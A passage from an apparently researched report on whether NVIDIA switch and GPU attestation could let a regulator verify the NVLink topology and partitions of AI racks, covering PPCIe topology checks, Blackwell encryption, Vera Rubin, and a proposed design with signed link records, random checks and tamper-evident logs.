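The March 2026 edition of the NVOS manual is unchanged in this respect. Its attestation chapter has two parts, SPDM and TPM, and the SPDM commands cover the same five eRoTs.

The Vera Rubin rack has a new switch chip, the NVLink6, which NVIDIA lists as an attesting device in its own right. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* gives the chip 51 measurement indexes, 32 of them reserved. The 19 in use cover firmware hashes, version numbers, device identifiers, debug tokens and several kinds of configuration.

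The configuration hashes that the chip signs probably do not cover its routes or partitions. NVIDIA lists six of these hashes and publishes reference values for five, so those five cannot depend on partitions that an operator chooses later. The sixth covers the "instance-based hardware configuration" and has no reference value. NVIDIA does not say what goes into it. The name suggests permanent features of the individual chip, and a hash of such features would not change with the partitions.

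Public documents do not establish what the Vera Rubin switch tray as a whole signs. NVIDIA lists the tray's user manual only by a document number in NVOnline, its portal for partners and customers. It has issued version 6.0 of its attestation guide, but the revision history gives no date for that version and leaves the list of changed sections blank. The tray could therefore have a signed fabric report that NVIDIA has not described publicly.

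Some evidence suggests that the problem was still open in mid-2026. In the abstract of a conference talk that June, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, mention the company's multi-node solution for confidential computing on Vera Rubin. They call it a "challenge" to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. They also list binding separate components into trusted subsystems among the difficulties they have met.

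### From genuine firmware to a truthful report

NVIDIA tells customers that attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". For the GB200 tray, the evidence falls well short of showing that a switch tray with genuine firmware must also report its partitions truthfully, though a regulator might conclude this from NVIDIA's statement.

The documented measurements do not cover the fabric manager, which NVIDIA ships inside the NVOS image as part of the NMX-Controller. The TPM quote covers the firmware and bootloaders that start the operating system, but NVIDIA lists no measurement of the applications that run afterwards. A tray could therefore pass every check while running an altered controller.

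A hash of the program would not be enough either, because the program's output also depends on its configuration. An administrator can install a new fabric manager configuration file with one command, so two trays with identical programs could be configured for different layouts. The evidence would have to include both the program and the configuration file, and the verifier would need a way to decide whether the configuration was acceptable.

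Evidence from start-up also reveals little about what an administrator does later. NVIDIA's provisioning software logs in to each switch, disables the rules that require strong passwords and installs another management program. It then applies the fabric manager configuration to one of the nine switches. These steps are ordinary in rack setup, but an operator with similar access might install a program that edits the controller's replies. To rule that out, the fabric manager would have to run where the administrator could not alter it, or the tray would need a record of changes that the administrator could not erase.

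A dishonest operator may be able to falsify a topology file without tampering with the fabric manager. An administrator can generate the file on the switch and send it to another machine, where the operator could edit it before passing it to a regulator. NVIDIA mentions no signature on the file. The same commands appear to let an administrator copy a topology file onto the switch from elsewhere, so finding a file there would not prove that the switch produced it.

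An encrypted connection to the controller would not solve this. NVIDIA supports TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, for connections between the controller and outside management software, but encryption is off by default and the operator chooses the certificates. TLS would stop a third party from altering the report in transit, but it would not protect the regulator from the operator or leave a signature on the report for someone else to check later.

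The report itself therefore needs a signature from a key in protected hardware, and that key would have to sign only reports that the genuine fabric manager produced. Otherwise, the administrator could submit a false report and get a valid signature.

The signature would also have to come from the right tray. Suppose an operator alters the software on a rack's leader switch and keeps an unaltered switch tray in a storeroom. The operator can forward the auditor's nonce from the leader switch to the spare tray, whose TPM returns a valid quote. This is a relay attack, one of the two kinds of attack that Nertney and Gilson want to prevent by binding components together. The auditor could detect it by matching the quote's certificate to a record of which tray is in which rack, but somebody would have to make that record on site and update it whenever a technician replaced a tray.

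## The topology check on eight-GPU servers and what encryption changed

An older, smaller NVIDIA server with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitch chips already produces the kind of evidence that the GB200 switch tray lacks. In Protected PCIe (PPCIe) mode, a verifier can attest all twelve chips and then check that they are connected as expected. NVIDIA built this check to protect customers' data, and the encryption hardware in its next generation of GPUs removed much of the reason for it.

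### Why Hopper customers had to trust the switches

In confidential computing, the customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* explains that NVLinks and switches normally fall outside the protected area. A GPU therefore has to encrypt data before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it. On Hopper, this is done by the copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves blocks of data. The extra step adds delay and can slow some workloads.

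PPCIe mode avoids the detour by sending data over NVLink unencrypted. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs over PCIe stays encrypted. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general release, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance and had extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. The switches had to be attested because they now handled readable data. A switch with altered firmware could copy that data, and a ninth GPU on the same switches might be able to read the other GPUs' memory.

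Attestation does not protect traffic on the NVLink wires. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a reply agrees that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that the attacker would need an analyser for a proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board. The reply describes Protected PCIe mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

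In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) limits the mode to air-cooled HGX servers in which one virtual machine receives all eight GPUs and all four switches.

### From counting chips to checking connections

NVIDIA's *Architecture* page divides the verification into 16 steps, which come down to these:

1. The tenant starts the verifier program. The tenant can have the evidence checked on the same machine or by NVIDIA's online attestation service.
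2. The program counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each one is configured for confidential computing.
3. It collects signed evidence from every GPU, or loads evidence that someone saved earlier, and has it checked.
4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
5. If the switches pass, it runs the topology check.
6. It sets the GPUs' ready state and prints the results.

The ready state allows the driver to accept work. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a tenant can also set it by hand, so a failed check does not stop a tenant from using the GPUs. This is reasonable when the check exists for the tenant's benefit, but a regulator could not rely on it to keep a non-compliant server idle.

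NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run. The program finds eight GPUs and four switches, generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and prints a final table of five stages, all marked "SUCCESS", the last of which is the topology check. The example does not show the connections that the program compared.

Anyone could type such a table, so a regulator would need the evidence behind it. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* shows how to run the verifier on saved files of GPU and switch evidence, along with a nonce. A regulator could choose the nonce, have the tenant collect the evidence, and check the files on its own computer. The regulator should require the same nonce in all twelve reports so that the tenant cannot combine new GPU evidence with old switch evidence. The standard program also inspects and unlocks the GPUs in the machine where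 it runs, so the regulator would probably have to adapt it.

### What the chips sign about their neighbours

After checking a report, the verifier produces a list of claims, which are statements such as "the nonce matches" or "the signature is valid". Most concern one chip. Version 3.0 of the format also has three claims about connections, two in NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* and one in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

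| Claim | Which chip's report | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis | GPU | Identifiers for the GPU's connections to switches |
| x-nvidia-switch-pdi | Switch | The switch's own identifier |
| x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis | Switch | Identifiers for the switch's connections to GPUs |

NVIDIA says PDI stands for "physical data interface", which leaves some doubt about whether an identifier belongs to a whole chip or to one of its links.

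A claim is the verifier's output, so its presence does not prove that the chip signed the information. For the GPU, version 2.6.3 of nvtrust, NVIDIA's open-source verification code, reads the switch identifiers from the "opaque data" in the GPU's response to an SPDM measurement request. The SPDM standard leaves this space for a manufacturer's own information, and the signature on the response covers it, so the GPU signs its list of switches together with the nonce. The switch's list of GPUs probably has the same protection, since switches also answer in SPDM format, but this part of the code handles only GPU reports.

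These lists have no published reference values because the identifiers differ from server to server. The verifier can instead compare the chips' reports with each other. A rack-scale topology report would also lack reference values, but PPCIe mode shows that a verifier can check such information without them.

NVIDIA says the topology check is meant to confirm that the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration, but does not say what the check compares. The claims would support the following comparison. Suppose a server has GPUs A to H and switches W to Z, and each identifier stands for one chip. All eight GPU reports should list W, X, Y and Z, and the verifier can match these against the identifiers that the four switches give for themselves.

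The comparison is harder in the other direction. Each switch should list eight GPUs, but a GPU's claims don't include its own PDI, so the verifier may be unable to match an entry in a switch's list to a particular GPU's report. Counting mostly solves this problem. If eight different GPUs report a connection to switch W, and W lists exactly eight GPUs, W's list has no entry left for a ninth.

This gives the upper bound that reports from GPUs alone cannot provide. If a developer submitted reports from six GPUs and said it had removed the other two, the switches' lists would still show eight. If it replaced one GPU's report with a report from another server, that GPU would list the other server's switches, and the comparison would fail.

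Before relying on the result, a regulator would need to know how a chip learns its neighbour's identifier and whether the neighbour has to prove that the identifier is its own. Neither claims guide explains this. If a chip accepts any identifier that arrives over the link, someone with physical access might be able to insert a device that gives a false one. The program also collects the GPU evidence before the switch evidence, so the two sets describe slightly different moments.

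NVIDIA marks the identifiers of neighbouring chips as optional, and the older version 2.0 of the claims omits them. A report can therefore pass the ordinary checks without including any information about connections, so a regulator would have to require the lists of identifiers. The regulator could not do this by changing the rules in NVIDIA's program, because the PPCIe policy files are built in and users cannot configure them.

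Outside researchers have also had few chances to test the mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State, used a server with eight H100 GPUs but ran its experiments on one GPU at a time because the server's platform did not support the multi-GPU configuration.

### Eight GPUs out of a hundred thousand

The topology check confirms one standard layout rather than measuring an unknown one, because NVIDIA supports PPCIe mode only with eight GPUs and four switches. Each of the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 Hopper GPUs could return the same table of successes, and the lists would not show which servers were working together.

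The lists also describe connections but not permissions, since none of the claims contains a partition number or a route. This hardly matters in PPCIe mode, where one tenant has the whole server, but it would matter in a partitioned NVL72.

The lists make it hard to mix chips from different servers, but they do not prevent a relay attack that uses a whole server. A developer could forward the regulator's nonce to an unmodified server elsewhere, and all twelve reports would be genuine and consistent with each other.

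In principle, the same method could cover a GB200 rack. Each of the 72 GPUs would sign a list of the 18 switch chips it connects to, and each switch chip would sign a list of the 72 GPUs. Each of the 1,296 links would then appear in two reports, one from each end.

### Encrypted links on Blackwell

Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic at close to full link speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. Customers therefore no longer have to choose between speed and encryption, as they did with Hopper. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a multi-GPU mode in which one CVM can have up to eight Blackwell GPUs connected by encrypted NVLinks.

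The software arrived after the white paper, which is dated August 14, 2025. NVIDIA's release notes from that month list only single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that servers with eight B200 GPUs were running with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

If only the GPUs have the keys, a compromised switch could copy the traffic but not read it, so customers no longer need to trust the switch to keep their data confidential. AES-GCM, the method Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for encrypting data that enters or leaves the GPU, also attaches a tag that exposes any change to the data. If NVLink uses the same method, altered traffic would fail the receiving GPU's check. The switch could still delay or drop traffic, but these confidential modes don't try to prevent denial of service.

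Public documentation suggests that the Blackwell mode collects no evidence from switches:

- Google Cloud's attestation interface accepts three kinds of NVIDIA evidence: single-GPU, Protected PCIe and multi-GPU. It describes the PPCIe kind as covering eight Hopper GPUs and four NVSwitches, whereas its description of the multi-GPU kind refers to a list of GPU quotes and mentions no switches.
- NVIDIA's *Attestation* page gives an LS10 switch that supports PPCIe mode as a prerequisite for switch attestation. The LS10 is the switch chip in Hopper servers.
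- *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes GPUs that release their session keys after a remote party has checked CPU and GPU evidence.

None of this is conclusive. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* distinguishes Hopper's PPCIe mode from Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, but that alone does not show what evidence each mode collects. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* tells administrators of NVSwitch-based servers to assign all of a node's GPUs and switches to the same virtual machine. A tenant could therefore control the switches without receiving any signed evidence from them.

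Newer GPU reports contain a flag that gives the GPU's mode as single-GPU, multi-GPU or PPCIe. NVIDIA's verifier fails the whole set if some GPUs are in single-GPU mode and others in multi-GPU mode. This test catches a badly configured server, but it does not count the GPUs or show what connects them. Older reports have no flag, and the verifier skips the test for them.

NVIDIA has published few figures on how much these protections reduce performance. On its product page for confidential computing, it advertises up to 98% of the performance of unprotected systems and notes that results depend on the workload, platform and configuration. In the August 2025 release notes for Hopper, it warned that PPCIe mode could slow applications by up to 10% with version 2.26.2 of NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs. The next version fixed the problem, so this figure does not measure the mode's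 normal slowdown.

### Vera Rubin and the return of the switch

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. Its product page describes a unified security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Protecting a rack is harder than protecting a server. If each of the 18 compute trays runs its own operating system, as in the GB200 rack, no single virtual machine can control all the GPUs, and the software on each tray needs evidence that the other 17 trays can be trusted.

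Nertney and Gilson addressed this problem at the Confidential Computing Summit on June 23, 2026. Their abstract includes NVSwitches among the devices that NVIDIA has to attest as one system, so link encryption has not made switch attestation irrelevant. They do not explain why the switches are included. One possible reason is that NVSwitch chips can add up numbers from several GPUs as the data passes through, reducing GPU traffic. A switch ordinarily cannot do this with data it cannot decrypt. If the Vera Rubin switches perform these sums on confidential data, they need access to it, and customers would have the same reason to attest them as on Hopper.

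NVIDIA introduced attestation in the NVLink6 switch chip itself, but verifying a switch's firmware doesn't by itself give a customer a list of the GPUs attached to it.

The abstract describes three difficulties NVIDIA has faced. Companies implement attestation inconsistently, and there are gaps in the standards for attestation policy, the rules for deciding which evidence is acceptable. The third difficulty, and the one most closely related to a topology claim, is binding separate components into a trusted subsystem to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a substitution attack, someone replaces a component with another that can pass the same checks.

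The PPCIe lists solve a small part of this problem by tying eight GPUs to four switches. They do not include the CPU, which has its own manufacturer and form of evidence. Intel's attestation service can check the CPU's evidence together with that of up to eight NVIDIA GPUs, which Intel considers better than checking GPUs alone. However, two valid reports in one request do not by themselves prove that the CPU and the GPUs are in the same machine, and a Vera Rubin rack has 36 CPUs to account for.

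Nertney and Gilson also mention out-of-band attestation, which normally means collecting evidence through a management connection rather than the customer's own software. This could help a regulator who wants evidence from an uncooperative tenant, provided the operator cooperates.

There was little public evidence of deployment in early December 2026. NVIDIA's page describes Rubin as the third generation of its confidential computing, but none of the page's customer examples names a Vera Rubin installation. One example, from Dell and SpaceXAI, uses Blackwell GPUs. Another covers Apple's plan to use NVIDIA's technology in Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's larger AI models, but does not specify a GPU generation.

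### Private data and complete lists

A confidentiality customer wants to establish that nobody else can read its data. A regulator who asks about topology wants to establish that these chips, and only these, are connected. On Hopper, the customer's question led to some of the regulator's evidence, because an unknown GPU on an unencrypted network could be a spy. Encryption separates the two questions, as a few cases show:

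| What happens in the server or rack | Confidentiality customer | Regulator checking the layout |
|---|---|---|
| An extra GPU connects to the switches but has no key | Safe, because the GPU cannot read the traffic | Needs to know, because the count is wrong |
| The customer adds an extra GPU and gives it a key | Safe, because the customer chose to do it | Needs to know, and may be looking for exactly this |
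| A switch runs altered firmware | Safe if only the GPUs can decrypt the traffic | Cannot trust the switch's list of GPUs |
| The list of GPUs is correct, but confidential mode is off | At risk, because the operator may read the data | Has the right answer |

The second row is the most important for governance. Confidential computing assumes that the customer is honest and the host may not be. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes an attacker who can control the host's operating system, move GPUs between virtual machines and detach them from the server. The customer's virtual machine is trusted and has full authority to configure the GPU. But a regulator checking a training run may suspect the customer, and the program that collects the evidence could be running under that customer's control.

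NVIDIA's newest arrangement for AI companies, which it calls confidential bare metal, makes this conflict sharper. AI labs control dedicated machines and do their own verification, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This should protect a lab's model from the provider, but it also means that the checks are performed by the lab, the company a regulator most wants to check.

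The physical threats differ as well. NVIDIA's confidential modes cover basic physical attacks, such as a device that reads traffic on the PCIe connection, but not sophisticated ones. A cloud customer can often accept this, because a provider caught opening up its chips would lose business. A treaty verifier might face a government that owns the data centre and has years to work on the hardware.

A regulator could use encryption if it issued the keys itself, as in one of the limits O'Gara and colleagues describe. Blackwell has encryption hardware on its links, but NVIDIA designed the confidential mode for the customer. The mode can keep strangers out of a group of GPUs, but it does not stop the customer from making the group larger.

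Confidential modes also remove information that a regulator might want. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable their performance counters in full confidential mode, because the counters could reveal what a program is doing. The GPUs also let the server's management controller read only anonymous data about the card's health. These restrictions keep the operator from spying on a tenant, but they would make it harder for an auditor to tell whether the tenant is training a model.

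## What a provable topology claim would need

A topology claim is a statement of which accelerators are connected, through which switches and in which partitions, at a given time. An operator might claim that one of its NVL72 racks currently has 72 GPUs, 64 in one partition and eight in another. NVIDIA's public documents describe no product that could prove this to an outsider who distrusts the operator. Most of the necessary parts are familiar from GPU attestation, the topology check on Hopper servers and research on other kinds of network, so it is possible to sketch the minimum a verifier would need.

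### Six requirements

| Requirement | What could supply it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic devices | A certified signing key in every GPU and switch chip | The operator could simulate a rack in software |
| Signed link neighbours | Each GPU and switch chip, for its own ports | The reports show that the chips exist, but not that they are connected |
| Signed partition membership | The switch chips' routing tables and the GPUs' partition keys | A divided rack looks the same as an undivided one |
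| Freshness | The verifier's nonce, and chips that read their ports after receiving it | The operator can replay a report from before it changed the partitions |
| Completeness | The switch chips, if they report every port | The operator can leave out some of the GPUs |
| Binding to one rack | Matching link records and a register of keys made on site | The operator can mix evidence from several racks or let another rack answer |

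GPUs already prove they are authentic, and their method could also protect a topology report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a GPU computes its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and the measurements of certain firmware, so different firmware should give a different key. A switch chip could compute a key for topology reports from its own secret and the code that reads its ports. An operator who altered that code could then no longer sign with the old key. A legitimate update would also change the key, so the verifier would have to accept a new key after each update.

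A link record needs only four entries: the GPU's identifier, the switch chip's identifier, and the port number at each end. NVIDIA's software already has names for all four. The partition guide also lists requests called GetConnCount and GetConnInfoList, which presumably return the number of connections and their details, but the guide does not describe the responses or mention a signature.

A signed record is of little use if the neighbour's identifier is false. The chips at the two ends of a link would therefore have to exchange nonces and check each other's signatures, much as in the adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe. Otherwise, someone could splice a device into the cable and have it announce another chip's identifier.

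Evidence of a partition should come from the hardware that enforces it, because an administrator may be able to change what the fabric manager reports. Each switch chip could sign a table of which ports may send traffic to which others. With one bit for every ordered pair of ports, the table for a 72-port chip would take 5,184 bits, or 648 bytes, and the tables for all 18 chips would fit in 12 kilobytes. Since NVIDIA does not explain whether the switches or the GPUs compare partition keys, each GPU should also sign its partition key.

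A nonce alone does not make the evidence fresh, because a chip could put a new signature on a list of neighbours that it compiled at start-up. The chips would all have to read their ports after the nonce arrived and answer within the same short period. Otherwise, an administrator could change the partitions after the GPUs had answered but before the switches did.

To check that a report is complete, the verifier relies on the fixed number of ports on each switch chip. The chip must report on all 72, including any that are empty, broken or disabled. A report with 68 entries would be invalid, whatever the operator said about the other four.

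A scheme for certifying quantum key distribution networks, which deliver encryption keys over optical links through relay stations, suggests how to bind the evidence together. In *Certifying Hidden Paths* (Colombo, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2026), an auditor signs every station and link separately but puts the same random tag in all the signatures, so that an operator cannot combine parts from different certifications.

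The links in an NVL72 help show which GPUs share a rack, since a GPU from another rack would list the other rack's switch chips as its neighbours. But a consistent set of reports does not show which rack produced it. To identify the rack, an inspector would have to visit it and record the public keys of its 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips.

Keeping this register up to date would take more work than creating it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates, from Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, that large clusters have one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 48 failures a day. Not all would require new hardware, but an inspector could hardly attend every replacement. The verifier might instead accept any new GPU with a valid certificate, provided the rack's GPU count stayed the same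 and the old GPU did not appear in another rack.

### A rack split into 64 and 8

Suppose the operator puts 16 compute trays in partition 1 and the other two in partition 2. Each GPU has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, which gives these totals:

| | Compute trays | GPUs | Links | Ports on each switch chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition 1 | 16 | 64 | 1,152 | 64 |
| Partition 2 | 2 | 8 | 144 | 8 |
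| Whole rack | 18 | 72 | 1,296 | 72 |

The check could go like this:

1. The verifier sends the operator a nonce, and the operator passes it to all 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips.
2. Each GPU signs the nonce, its partition key and its 18 link records. Each switch chip signs the nonce, its 72 link records and its table of permitted traffic.
3. The verifier checks the 90 signatures against the keys in its register.
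4. It looks for every link in two reports. If GPU 10 reports that its port 3 leads to port 10 of switch chip 3, that switch chip must report that its port 10 leads to port 3 of GPU 10. The 2,592 records should form 1,296 pairs, with 1,152 for partition 1 and 144 for partition 2.
5. It checks the switches' tables of permitted traffic. There are 64 × 8 = 512 ways to choose one GPU from each partition, and no switch chip should allow traffic between any of these pairs.

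The last step is necessary because the wiring is the same however the operator divides the rack. If all 72 GPUs were in one partition, the verifier would still find 1,296 matching links. Only the partition keys and the tables would differ.

Suppose the operator wants to hide one compute tray from partition 1. It submits reports from only 68 GPUs and claims that the partitions have 60 and eight GPUs. The 68 reports are genuine, and all 1,224 of their links match the switches' records. But those records show 1,296 active ports. The other 72 ports, four on each switch chip, have no declared partner. Since each GPU uses 18 ports, four GPUs must be missing, and the switches' records would include their identifiers.

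The GPU reports alone could not reveal this. Every NVLink from a GPU leads to a switch, so a GPU's list of neighbours never includes another GPU.

Omitting a switch chip as well would not help the operator. Each of the 68 declared GPUs has a link to that chip, so the verifier would find 68 unmatched GPU ports. Omitting all 18 switch chips would leave every link from the declared GPUs unmatched. To hide any chip from this check, the operator has to omit everything connected to it, directly or through other chips, which in an NVL72 is the whole rack.

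An entirely undeclared rack stays invisible because no NVLink connects it to a declared NVL72, even if the two racks are in adjacent rows and work on the same job over InfiniBand. In the two-rack NVL36x2, however, trunk links from the declared rack would reveal its partner.

The operator could also switch the tray off before the check. The switches would then report 72 inactive ports, just as they would for an empty slot. A claim that the domain had 68 working GPUs would be true at that moment, but the operator could turn the tray back on a minute later, so the verifier also has to time the check carefully.

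### Random checks and a permanent log

If a forbidden configuration is in force 10% of the time, a check at a random moment has a 90% chance of missing it. The probability that at least one of 30 independent checks catches it is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

or about 96%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* uses the same formula for checking traffic records, where 3,200 random samples would detect misreporting in 0.1% of them with the same probability.

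If the verifier picks each moment at random from the whole year, the chance of detection is the same whether the operator breaks the rule for 2.4 hours a day or for five weeks in a row. A regular check every Monday morning would be much easier to evade. Violations that take up less of the year are harder to catch. If the operator breaks the rule only 1% of the time, 30 checks have a 26% chance of catching a violation, and the verifier would need about 320 checks to reach 96%.

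All these figures depend on the operator being unable to change the rack after receiving the nonce. An administrator can set up a partition in a few seconds, so the answers would have to arrive faster than that, perhaps within a second. With a longer deadline, the operator's software could hold back the nonce, restore the permitted partitions and then collect accurate reports from all 90 chips. This would probably interrupt the operator's job, but the operator might accept 30 interruptions a year.

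*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes this weakness in small devices such as energy sensors. Malicious software can erase itself when it detects an attestation request, even if it could not predict when the request would come. The device passes the check, and the attacker can then reinstall the software.

A strict deadline also makes missed answers hard to judge, since an operator can always say that a rack was under repair. *ERASMUS* (2017), a design for devices that measure themselves, points out that malicious software could pretend it had to abort every measurement. The verifier therefore needs a policy, or outside information, to decide which excuses to accept. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a 72-GPU rack would fail unexpectedly about once every 29 days. An operator who blamed repairs for ten missed checks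 out of 30 would need to explain why its rack was out of service a third of the time.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose keeping a record inside the device instead. A small hardware circuit records when the program memory last changed, and the device includes this time in its authenticated report. The verifier learns which program is present and how long it has been there. One version needs a secure clock, while the other needs no clock but must authenticate the verifier's requests. They built both for microcontrollers with very little memory and formally verified the implementations.

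A switch chip could apply the same idea to its links and partitions. One date would be enough for a rack that seldom changes, but some operators' software repartitions racks many times a day, so the chip would need to record the whole sequence. It could do this in the same way as a TPM register:

new log value = H(old log value ‖ time ‖ change)

The operator would store the full list of changes, and the chip would sign the latest log value. If the operator deleted or altered an entry, recomputing the chain would give the verifier a value that doesn't match the signed one.

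A forbidden partition that lasted ten seconds would appear in such a log, whereas 30 random checks would almost certainly miss it. The deadline would also matter less, because restoring the permitted partitions would add an entry rather than remove the evidence. But a log requires new hardware. The chip itself must record each change to its tables, or an administrator could bypass the log. The log's latest value must also survive restarts and factory resets, which can erase the fabric manager's record today. When a technician replaced a switch tray, the verifier would need a final signed value from the old tray.

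Random checks require less hardware support than a log and suit rules that an operator would have to break for a long time to benefit. A limit on the partitions used for a months-long training run might be such a rule. A log would be better for detecting brief breaches, such as giving one tenant access to another's GPUs.

### Which threats the design answers

| Threat | What the design does about it |
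|---|---|
| An administrator alters the fabric manager or its records | Answers it, if the chips read their own tables and the administrator cannot use their keys |
| The operator substitutes reports from another rack for some of the evidence | Answers it, because the links would not match |
| Another complete rack answers the request | Answers it only if the verifier has a register of the right rack's keys |
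| The operator disables ports during a check | Reports the ports as inactive, but needs random checks or a log to catch their later use |
| Someone tampers with the chips or cables | Does not answer it |
| Someone obtains the manufacturer's signing key | Does not answer it, though a register of keys limits the damage |

Taking the evidence from 90 separate chips instead of the fabric manager protects against administrators. An administrator could still block the reports, but the verifier would notice they were missing.

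Physical tampering is much harder to rule out. Someone could place a device between a GPU and a switch that forwards the identity check and then lets a second GPU share the link, so the switch would count one GPU instead of two. Encryption would make this more difficult because the second GPU would need the session key, but a compromised GPU could supply it. Data can also leave a GPU through its PCIe connection to the CPU and reach other chips. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to be slower than direct links, but an NVSwitch would have no record of it.

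An attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could simulate a rack with 90 valid certificates and 1,296 matching links. A government could do the same by ordering the manufacturer to cooperate. The register of keys helps because the keys in forged certificates would not match those an inspector had recorded from real hardware.

But the inspector also must know that the hardware is sound. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single technique for checking chip design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival states, where one side may regard NVIDIA as the other side's supplier.

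### Timing the GPUs

A verifier who doubts the switches could look for evidence that does not rely on their signatures. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tests one method that needs no manufacturer's key. A small program measures how many clock cycles each of a GPU's processing units takes to read different parts of its memory. The times depend on the chip's physical layout, so together they form a fingerprint. The program condenses the measurements into a summary and a set of hashes, which a verifier can check without a GPU.

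The June 2026 experiments used five rented GPUs. On an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours, the timings varied by a median of 0.09 cycles, and the correlation between the first map and later ones stayed above 0.9997. The researchers then mixed the timings of 358 processing units from the RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, and their program assigned every unit to the right GPU.

The timings also showed what kind of chip each machine contained. On a B200, a processing unit needed 278 cycles to read memory on its own die and 308 to read memory on the other. An H200 showed a similar gap of 31 cycles between two halves of its cache, while the older V100 showed no division. A provider who charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble producing the B200's pattern.

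For location, the researchers measured how long signals took to travel between the GPU's host and computers in known places. A signal cannot exceed the speed of light, so a short delay puts an upper limit on the distance. Measurements from 168 computers placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. A test with 30 measurement points was less precise and could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia. The fingerprint is supposed to stop a distant machine from answering for the GPU.

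The word "topology" in the paper's title refers to the layout inside one GPU, and none of the experiments measured an NVLink domain. The fingerprint test compared two different products, but an NVL72 contains 72 GPUs of the same model, which are harder to tell apart. The paper relies on earlier research for that case. A location accurate to 44 kilometres cannot distinguish two racks in the same building.

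The paper assumes an honest tenant who distrusts the provider, so the method may be less reliable when the person running the program is under suspicion. A dishonest operator could presumably record a GPU's stable timings once and send similar numbers later, unless the verifier controlled the program and changed what it measured.

Timing could in principle help with NVLink as well. If GPU 1 reads GPU 2's memory at NVLink speed, the two are probably in the same partition, and a program could repeat this for every pair. That would test whether the 64 GPUs in a partition can communicate, but it would not rule out a 65th that stayed idle during the test. A failed read proves little, because the operator could make it fail on purpose. Timing, like the GPUs' own reports, therefore gives a lower bound on the size of a partition, and only the switches' complete lists of ports give an upper bound.

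### Recorders and inspectors

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes to record traffic with devices outside the computers. A gateway would sit on the connections between a data centre and the rest of the world and work roughly as follows:

1. It overwrites parts of each message's header that could carry hidden signals, using random numbers to which both sides have contributed.
2. It releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry much information.
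3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

The operator and the verifier do not have to trust each other's processors, because optical splitters give both of them a copy of the light in the fibre. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can detect interference with the hashes.

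The gateway monitors traffic at the edge of the data centre. NVLink traffic never leaves the rack, so the gateway would not count GPUs or show how an operator had divided a rack. It is meant to prevent an operator from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work, but small choices in the wording of a model's answers could still conceal about 40 megabits of data per second in a cluster of 200,000 fully used GPUs. At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Nobody has yet tested the full device, and the design assumes that guards or sensors can rule out every other connection.

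Similar recorders inside the data centre would be more useful for topology. The paper mentions taps on the network between the computers as future work. If these taps covered the InfiniBand or Ethernet links of every declared rack, they could detect traffic to an undeclared rack, which NVSwitches cannot do. They would still miss a hidden rack that did not communicate with the declared ones.

Inspectors can look for such racks directly, count trays, record keys and seal cabinets, but they cannot see a partition by looking at the cables. Between visits, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power meters to compare a site's activity with its declared work. This requires a detailed model of the work, because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, and no simple rule converts power into computation. In a cluster of 1,389 racks, one more would raise power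 use by only 0.07%. The same paper proposes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology and might reveal a rack that the meters missed.

### Proving the answer without showing the rack

Operators may have good commercial reasons to withhold the full evidence. The link records identify every GPU, and the partition tables could show how many customers share a rack and how much each one rents. A log would also show when customers arrived and left. But a regulator may only need to know how many GPUs the domain has, or whether any partition has more than 64.

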